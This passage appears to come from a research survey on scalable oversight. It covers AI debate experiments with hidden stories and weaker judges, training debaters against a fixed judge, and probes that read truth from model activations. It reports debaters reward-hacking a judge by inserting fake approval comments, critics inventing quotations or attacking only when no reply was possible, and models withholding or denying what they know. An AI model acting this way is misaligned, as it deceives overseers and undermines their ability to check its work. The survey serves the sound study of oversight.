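Khan and colleagues got better debates out of GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, by having it write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy, which had not read the story, picked the one it found most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. For the main test with people, 21 trained judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The model judges and the human judges were right this often:

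| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

Khan and colleagues' more important finding is that debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer. They made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how each model selected or revised its arguments, then rated them in a tournament, much as chess players are rated. The advantage of defending the right answer was larger for stronger debaters. Stronger debaters therefore made the judge more accurate, whereas stronger consultants made the judge less accurate. This supports Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these models and stories.

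Some of that advantage may come from the models' earlier training. Models trained to be honest often concede when told to defend a false answer, which makes judging easy and inflates the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because a long story contains enough ambiguous passages to make a tempting wrong answer defensible. They also warned that their results might not carry over to deceptive models.

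In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. A more capable debater should choose better quotations, but it would still struggle when no short passage supports what it has understood from the whole story.

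### Rewarding debaters for winning

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to win debates against itself, rather than choosing the best of 16 arguments from an unchanged model. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier human and GPT-4 debates. Then, at each turn in a debate, it wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from both, recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, and trained the model to prefer the speech that led to more confidence, without telling it which answers were true.

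The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on past human judgements. Without that training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

With this self-play training, the debater's win rate against versions from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant.

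It is encouraging that a reward for winning led the model to quote more of what it had read. But the model had already learned from the transcripts to quote, so the reward strengthened an existing habit and didn't have to overcome any reluctance to disclose.

Arnesen and colleagues also worked out where debate's advantage came from by varying what the judge saw. Averaged over all stages of training, the results were:

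| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Consultants for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Consultants for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Consultants never see the opposing case, so the judge can get most of the benefit without either side replying to the other. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, were also as accurate as two-round debates. These results fit the earlier results from Parrish and colleagues and from the test in which debaters could only quote. In all of them, verified evidence selected by both sides seems to help the judge most.

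Replies may matter more when the debaters are skilled people. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

Later research has done little to update these numbers. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) kept the passage hidden from the judge and evolved the debaters' prompts to make the debaters more persuasive. One series of prompts advised debaters to present themselves as authorities on the topic, and the highest-rated prompt in that series advised them to pose as "the leading expert in the field". Selecting prompts that win debates can therefore encourage debaters to pose as experts as well as to disclose what they know.

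Much of the work in 2026 uses other tasks, so the main QuALITY results come from models of 2023 and 2024. Today's models would probably find better quotations, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers. In the newer work, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave the debaters no hidden text and relied on their greater general ability. It objects that hidden texts reduce the difference between debater and judge to a single factor, but it also notes that debate without a hidden text has not consistently beaten a judge who answers alone.

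### Was consultancy too easy to beat?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Unlike a chatbot, though, the consultant must argue for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. This can make debate look better than it would in a comparison with a model that chose its own answer.

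Suppose that a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time when defending a true answer and 40% of the time when defending a false one. With sides assigned at random, the judge's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.4) = 75\%.$$

If the consultant can instead choose which answer to defend, and the true answer is easier to defend on every question, a consultant trying to win will always defend the true one. The judge will then be right 90% of the time, even though neither the judge nor the consultant has become more skilful. If the false answer is easier to defend on some questions, the consultant will choose it there, and the judge will do worse on those questions.

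*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) makes the related point that a judge's accuracy in consultancy depends on assumptions about the consultant's behaviour. It proposes measuring how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In the example, the difference is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, regardless of how the consultant gets its side.

The argument for random assignment is that if consultants were usually right, a judge could score well by trusting them without learning to detect a lie. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, and acknowledged that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time. Consultancy is therefore a reasonable test of what happens when a model does try to mislead, but a poor estimate of how much debate would improve on an ordinary conversation.

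The "no help" column in Khan and colleagues' results avoids this problem, but it shows only that debaters who have read a story are useful to someone who hasn't. A better test for latent knowledge would compare debate with asking the model directly. In the same study, GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it read the story and answered for itself, compared with 76% for the model judge after a debate. The debaters' model would usually have given the answer if asked. The debate gave the judge some of the information it could not see, but there is no sign that the model was withholding that information.

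### If the model wanted to hide the passage

One of Parrish and colleagues' questions shows what would change if it were. In the story, an alien ship carries off a group of people. The question asks what the ship's main concern is, and the two answers are that it wants to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, which is correct, or to bounty hunters. As a debate with a hidden text, it might go like this:

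1. Alice and Bob, two copies of a model, read the story.
2. The researchers assign "its masters" to Alice and "bounty hunters" to Bob.
3. Bob quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and says that bounty hunters would want unharmed captives. The quotation is genuine.
4. Alice quotes a later line in which the passengers learn that the masters "merely wish to question and examine" them.
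5. The program verifies both quotations, and the judge decides for Alice.

Now suppose that earlier training had taught the model never to reveal what the masters want. Alice has still read the line, and quoting it would still win her the debate, since the program would verify it. Only step 4 changes. Alice leaves the line out and says that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is true but which the judge can't check. The judge then has a genuine quotation from Bob and an unsupported denial from Alice.

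Let $d$ be the probability that Alice quotes the line, and suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when she does and 50% when she doesn't. The judge's accuracy is then

$$0.9\,d + 0.5\,(1-d) = 0.5 + 0.4\,d.$$

Accuracy is 86% if Alice quotes the line 90% of the time, and 54% if she quotes it 10% of the time. In the QuALITY experiments, $d$ falls below 1 when debaters overlook a good passage. The debaters are told to support their case with quotations and have no reason to hide the best one, so the experiments can't measure $d$ for a model that does have such a reason.

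Step 2 also gives debate an advantage it wouldn't have in real use, because the researchers know the right answer and make sure one debater defends it. If the model chose its own answers, a disposition to hide the masters' intentions might lead both copies to say "bounty hunters", in which case neither would have an incentive to quote the line.

A document also differs from a belief because it exists outside the model, so the program can compare a quotation with the story. If the model had learned something during training and then learned to deny it, as Qwen3 did with the treatment of Uyghurs, the judge would need an independent source to check the model's claims. Khan and colleagues note that knowledge stored in a model's parameters may be hard to cite or verify, and Michael and colleagues say they haven't shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know.

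The QuALITY results are good evidence that disclosing a decisive fact helps a debater win and that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which are two of the four premises of the case for debate. The other two are that the opponent can state the hidden fact and that the judge can check it, and the design of the experiments guarantees both for most questions.

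## Experiments in which the judge sees the evidence but is weaker than the debaters

When researchers hide a text from the judge, they create a gap that anyone could close by handing over the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that every model they tried as a judge, even the weakest, did best when it read the article itself. Handing over evidence can't close a capability gap. A judge that can't find a bug in a program already has the whole program, just as the drone's operator already has the laser-ranging feed.

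This setup is closer to the position of people overseeing a model that understands more than they do. It also makes the judge's work harder, because the judge has to check a line of reasoning for itself, whereas a simple text match can confirm a quotation.

A critic's objection in these experiments may disclose knowledge that the other model withheld, or it may come from a new check. Suppose a model writes a program that crashes on an empty list, and a second copy of the model points this out. The first copy may have noticed the crash and not mentioned it, or neither copy may have known about it until the critic tried an empty list. The objection makes the final verdict more reliable in both cases, but it surfaces knowledge that a model would not state only in the first. The transcript looks the same either way, so telling the cases apart requires separate evidence of what the first copy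 knew.

### Mixed results in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used nine sets of two-choice questions. Most of the sets involved no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models took turns as judge.

Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy with assigned sides is easy to beat. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, whether debate did better than the judge answering alone depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did about equally well either way. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. For debate to help, it seemed that the judge had to be weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them.

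The study also looked separately at cases where a model defended the answer it would have given if asked directly. When nobody opposed the model, judges believed its wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. When it had an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some right ones. On questions with no hidden text, these effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same with or without an opponent.

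A model that answers a direct question wrongly is more likely to be mistaken than to be withholding the right answer. The opponents in these debates were therefore probably correcting errors, and there is no sign that they exposed anything the model had withheld.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and argues for that view. Neither is assigned a side. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

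The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the correct output grid exactly. A program can check answers to both, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which rewards a judge for recognising both correct and incorrect solutions. For correct solutions, let $TP$ be the number the judge approves, $FN$ the number it rejects, and $FP$ the number of incorrect solutions it approves by mistake. Then

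$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Swapping correct and incorrect in the same formula gives a score for spotting incorrect solutions. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

Suppose 80 out of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all of them is 80% accurate but never catches a mistake, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. A judge that approves 72 of the correct solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 incorrect ones is 84% accurate, and its macro-F1 is 0.75.

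The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking: no critic → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
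| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. When the researchers removed several instructions meant to make the judge sceptical and thorough, the judge's performance without a critic improved, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

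Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, measured by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the solution. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic and judge had nearly the same score.

The judge also had to test what the critic said. In one of the successful pairings, the critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

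These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough on its own. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

Another test suggests that the gap in ability between judge and debaters matters. Elasky and colleagues kept copies of Qwen3.5-122B as the debaters but replaced the 35B judge with the same 122B model. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Verdicts after a debate were about as good with either judge, but the 122B judge did better than the 35B judge without one.

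*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability. This fits the 2024 results, in which debate did not help Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters.

Most of the benefit came from a single critique. In the three successful pairings, the judge's verdict after only the critic's opening matched its verdict after a full debate 94 to 99% of the time. Adding a second proposer that solved the problem independently and defended its own solution did not provide the same benefit as a critic. On code, it made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

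The critics seem to have contributed new checks of the proposer's work. Models that solved 60 to 74% of the problems on their own could correctly assess 76 to 91% of finished solutions, so a copy that looks for mistakes can easily find one the proposer never noticed. The experiment gave the proposer no reason to hide a mistake it had seen.

Judges that benefited from debate scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer could therefore have learned almost as much by asking the stronger model whether the solution was correct. But that works only if the model answers honestly, which a developer can't assume of a model that withholds what it knows.

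### People with mistaken beliefs

A person may also judge badly because of a mistaken belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyses 507 human judgments about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The participant chose between two such statements, read a debate about them and then chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for their assigned sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant saw only one debate.

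Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had run a similar experiment on 121 claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 with sceptical views, and each judged several claims. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. In both experiments, the consultant argued for the correct side about half the time.

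| Topic | Help given | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known technologies | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known technologies | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The 16-point gain on little-known technologies is less impressive than it looks, because the participants who read a debate happened to start well below 50%. Even guessing afterwards would have raised their score by almost 9 points. They still finished about 9 points ahead of those who had questioned a consultant.

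More confident participants were more often right. Of the participants who had read a debate about the statements they were judging, 61% chose correctly, rising to 74% among those who were at least 75% confident. After the debate, some participants also answered a question about a different part of the same topic, and 58% were right. That could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that debate corrected the underlying belief.

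In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues also report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate.

When a consultant argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person switched to the false answer slightly more than half the time. Debate reduced these switches. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates.

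As in the experiments with hidden stories, the consultants left facts out only because the researchers had told them which side to defend. The debaters also had information that the judges lacked. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources, and Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knew facts about the unfamiliar technologies that most participants had never heard. So with human judges, these debates partly tested an information gap, even though no story was hidden.

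### Model judges that already knew the answer

In the technology experiment, the model judge Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time without any help, probably because its training data contained the facts. Its accuracy fell to 79% after it read debates, though the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change.

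The researchers also wrote false beliefs into some model judges' instructions, which produced something close to suppressed knowledge, but in the judge rather than a debater. Claude Sonnet 4 could answer most of the questions correctly without those instructions, but with them its accuracy fell to 13%. After debates in which one side always argued for the correct statement, its accuracy fell further, to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%.

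The judges were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so they may have been playing a role. Even so, these models usually didn't state an answer they knew, even after a good argument for it. This problem doesn't arise when a person judges the debate, but a developer who uses a model as the judge needs to be sure that it will report its own assessment.

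Rahman and colleagues got better results from role-playing judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates in which the debaters knew these roles, the role-playing judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role. The two experiments used different models, topics and instructions, so the difference in their results is hard to explain.

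### What a jury adds

Majority voting helped people in the technology experiment. Groups chose the right statement 43% of the time when they voted before reading a debate and 63% when they voted afterwards. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, the highest figure for any human group.

Discussing the debate in a group did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. In other groups, one person discussed the debate with two language models, and that person's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance.

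Discussion could make model judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers gave some members a true general belief and the others a false one. Making the panels reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The drop came mainly from panels in which two of the three members started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

Members tended to give in to the majority, and those with the right answer gave in more easily. When members didn't have to reach a consensus, outnumbered members who started with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 26% of the time, while those who started with the false belief adopted it only 18% of the time. This counts somewhat against the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, although it concerns discussion among judges, not debate between players rewarded for winning.

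Panels did better when they mixed several models with different personal backgrounds. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. Either the models or the backgrounds could explain the improvement. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, whether or not the members were all copies of one model.

### Training against a weaker judge

None of the debaters in these experiments was trained to win, so they could not have learned to exploit a judge's mistakes, a form of reward hacking. The Google DeepMind experiment in which reward overcame an instruction to mislead was part of a larger study of this problem.

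Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times, and it did not change during training. Alice, who wrote the solution, and Bob, who criticised it, each scored their share of the votes, so if six votes favoured Alice, Alice scored 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

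Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell. Alice had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, such as a remark that the judge was convinced. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

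With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed this much of the difference:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%.$$

The stability matters more than the extra two points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

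This success depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early experiments with no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

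When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations and claim that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the judge recover, although Alice also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with smaller models and easier problems. The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong. In longer debates, the critic would agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

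The proposer could still improve because it won more often with a better solution. But anyone who used the transcripts to find a solution's flaws would have received a lot of false information. Better answers after training are therefore not evidence that the debaters have become more honest with the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob could recognize a wrong solution and convince the judge that it was wrong. They ran two experiments, keeping Alice unchanged and rewarding Bob differently in each. Bob learned fairly well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn what worked.

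This is some of the best evidence that a model can know about an error and still fail to convey it to the judge, even when it has a strong incentive to do so. But the two rewards are not directly comparable, and some of Bob's skill at classifying came from training on the right answers. The experiment also doesn't show how often Bob had identified a specific mistake rather than just sensed that a solution was poor.

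Bob's better critiques pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims. Alice may have skipped a step because it was hard to justify or because it seemed obvious. Alice's private reasoning, which neither Bob nor the judge could see, might help show which. If Bob raised a doubt that appears there but not in the written solution, Bob disclosed something Alice withheld. Otherwise, Bob more likely found the problem independently, though a model can also know things that never appear in its written reasoning.

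### Whether the critic has to be rewarded for winning

The argument that debate can surface withheld knowledge depends on rewarding the critic for exposing its opponent. If a critic without that reward helps just as much, the benefit probably comes from having a second copy of the model examine the answer.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. Choosing the solutions that scored best imitates a proposer trained to win, and choosing the critiques that lower the score most imitates a trained critic. The researchers could therefore strengthen each player separately.

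On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy because the judge favoured some wrong solutions. Adding an ordinary critique of each solution reversed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to accuracy on programming problems, formal mathematics or grid puzzles.

The experiment covered only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit, and could select only from critiques that the model already tended to write. A proposer that keeps learning may also find tricks that an unchanging critic misses, which may be why Kenton and colleagues found that Bob had to train alongside Alice.

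Selection, like training, can't reward a disclosure that never occurs. If a model discloses a fact in one in 1,000 critiques, there is a 95% chance that none of 50 independent critiques mentions it. None of the 28 problems involved a fact that the model had learned to hide, so the experiment could not test whether a reward for winning would make the model reveal one.

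## Reading knowledge from a model's activations with probes

In a debate, a model has to state a fact before the judge can use it. A probe works from the model's activations instead, so it can rate a statement as false even when the model states that it is true.

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. People collect statements they are sure about and label each one true or false.
2. They run the statements through the model and record the activations at one layer. A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every word or punctuation mark. Researchers often use the list for the full stop at the end of the statement.
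3. They find a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.
4. They score a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction.

Write $x$ for the list of activations. One common method, logistic regression, gives each number in the list a weight and estimates the probability that the statement is true as

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

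The dot product $w \cdot x$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to the values that make the labels most probable.

A simpler method takes the average activations of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and uses the difference between them as the direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Suppose a model had only two activations, with these values for four statements:

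| Statement | Label | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | true | (3, 2) |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (0, 1) |
| 61 is larger than 54 | true | (5, 4) |
| 61 is larger than 74 | false | (2, 3) |

The activations average (4, 3) for the true statements and (1, 2) for the false ones, so $\theta = (3, 1)$. The dot products with $\theta$ are 11 and 19 for the true statements and 1 and 9 for the false ones. The dot product at the midpoint between the two averages is 10, so the probe classifies any statement above 10 as true. A new statement with activations (4, 1) has a dot product of 13, so the probe classifies it as true.

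Logistic regression, if trained for long enough, settles on a different direction, (1, −1). This direction also classifies all four statements correctly, scoring true ones 1 and false ones −1. The topic doesn't affect the score, because moving from cities to numbers adds (2, 2) to the activations, which contributes 0. But to turn a false statement's activations into those of the matching true statement, we have to add (3, 1), not (1, −1). A direction can therefore classify statements accurately without being the one along which activations change when a false statement becomes true.

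### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this problem in Meta's Llama 2 models, using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Their probe scores a statement from its activations $x$ and the difference of means $\theta$. For statements that resemble the training data, they use the corrected score $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, where $\Sigma$ measures how the activations vary among statements with the same label. For unfamiliar statements, they use $\theta^\top x$.

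In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Shared subject matter or wording can't easily explain this. The probes also weren't just detecting likely text. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements where, as in this example, likely text is often false.

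Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations to test whether the model relied on the truth direction. They gave the model statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unlabelled false one, and added the truth direction to the activations of that last statement. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it would a true one. In the model with 13 billion parameters, a difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 and a logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although the two probes classified statements about equally well.

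A truth direction may represent what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that uncontroversial statements can't separate the two. This is the same problem as telling the direct translator from the human simulator. A probe trained on SmartVault scenes that people understand might find the model's representation of where the diamond is, or of where a person watching would think it is, and either would fit every label.

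### Models with a planted quirk

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe keeps following the truth when a model's output does not. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, the model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counted as correct. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

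They trained probes only on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. This imitates the position of people who can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best probe reached 0.79. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered

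$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 76\%$$

of the difference, or 75% before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, the figure was 89%.

In Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. Probes on middle layers usually kept predicting the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the output instead. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a similar split for whether a maths problem can be solved. The model's knowledge and its stated answer lay along different directions in its activations, and the stated answer was easier to read.

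Mallen and colleagues' result is good evidence that a model can keep a usable representation of the truth while its output is false. But some of the test questions asked whether Bob *thinks* that a city is a regional capital, and a model that reports Bob's mistaken opinion isn't denying the truth. The quirk was also tied to a name and added in one short round of training, which may leave the original knowledge more intact than years of commercial development would.

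### Six pairs of answers

Ordinary models have no planted quirk, so it is less obvious that their activations hold anything their output doesn't. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Gekhman and colleagues. Given pairs of correct and incorrect answers, their probe ranked the correct one higher more often than any output method did, with an average relative improvement of 40%.

One of the paper's questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is tricky because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Google's Gemma scored five of the six candidate answers.

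| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them gets two pairs right, because "Volvo" ranks above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but "Volvo Buses" ranks last. Asking the model to check each answer gets three pairs right, since a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe gets all six right, so its score on this question is 1 and the best output score is 0.5, a relative gap of 100%.

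The probe ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first but gave it a probability below one half. A user who accepted only answers above that level would have rejected every candidate, so the correct ranking does not show that the probe can identify a correct answer.

To keep the probe from learning the facts from its labels, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no person, company or work in the training questions appeared in the test questions. They also repeated the experiment with fewer sampled answers on Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than the Llama, and found a gap of 12.5%, close to the Llama's 14%.

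### Stronger ways of reading the output

A probe's apparent advantage depends on the method it is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a direction in the activations to choose between the answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared this with ranking the answers by the probability the model assigns to their text after the question. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction was more accurate by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, it was more accurate by 38 to 52 points.

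Another way to read a model's output is to give the model all the options, each labeled with a letter, and use the probabilities it assigns to the letters as scores. A probe's large advantage over the first method therefore doesn't show that the right answer is missing from the output.

A model's output probabilities can contain a judgement that its text does not show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe did so with an AUROC of 0.964, which is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it would seem from the model's answers alone.

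The score difference might be 5 or 6 for valid conclusions and 3 or 4 for invalid ones. Every valid conclusion then ranks above every invalid one, but the model outputs "yes" whenever the difference is above zero, so it always outputs "yes". Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the score difference fell to 0.008.

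Villuri and colleagues distinguish three conditions that look identical in a model's answers:

- The judgement is *miscalibrated* if the output scores rank the cases well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Adjusting the threshold fixes this.
- It is *concealed* if a probe can read it but the output scores can't reveal it. Someone then needs access to the activations.
- It is *absent* if neither works. On a task that involved tracking an ant's position through four to six moves, both methods were close to guessing.

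Most of what they found was miscalibration. But miscalibration can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order of the scores.

Two features of their experiment could explain the result. The model checked one candidate at a time, and it may judge better when it sees the alternatives side by side. The questions were also so obscure that the models' ordinary answers were right only about 21% of the time. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, found a similar pattern when they asked language models for statistics about regions and companies. For common figures such as population, the models' written answers were at least as accurate as a linear model trained on the activations. The linear model was much more accurate for rare figures, such as the share of a county's mortgages in serious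 arrears.

The large gain on TruthfulQA may have a related cause. A model that has learned to predict human writing will give common misconceptions a high probability, which causes errors in a method that ranks answers by how probable their text is. If this explains the gain, activations are most useful on the questions people most often get wrong, but one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

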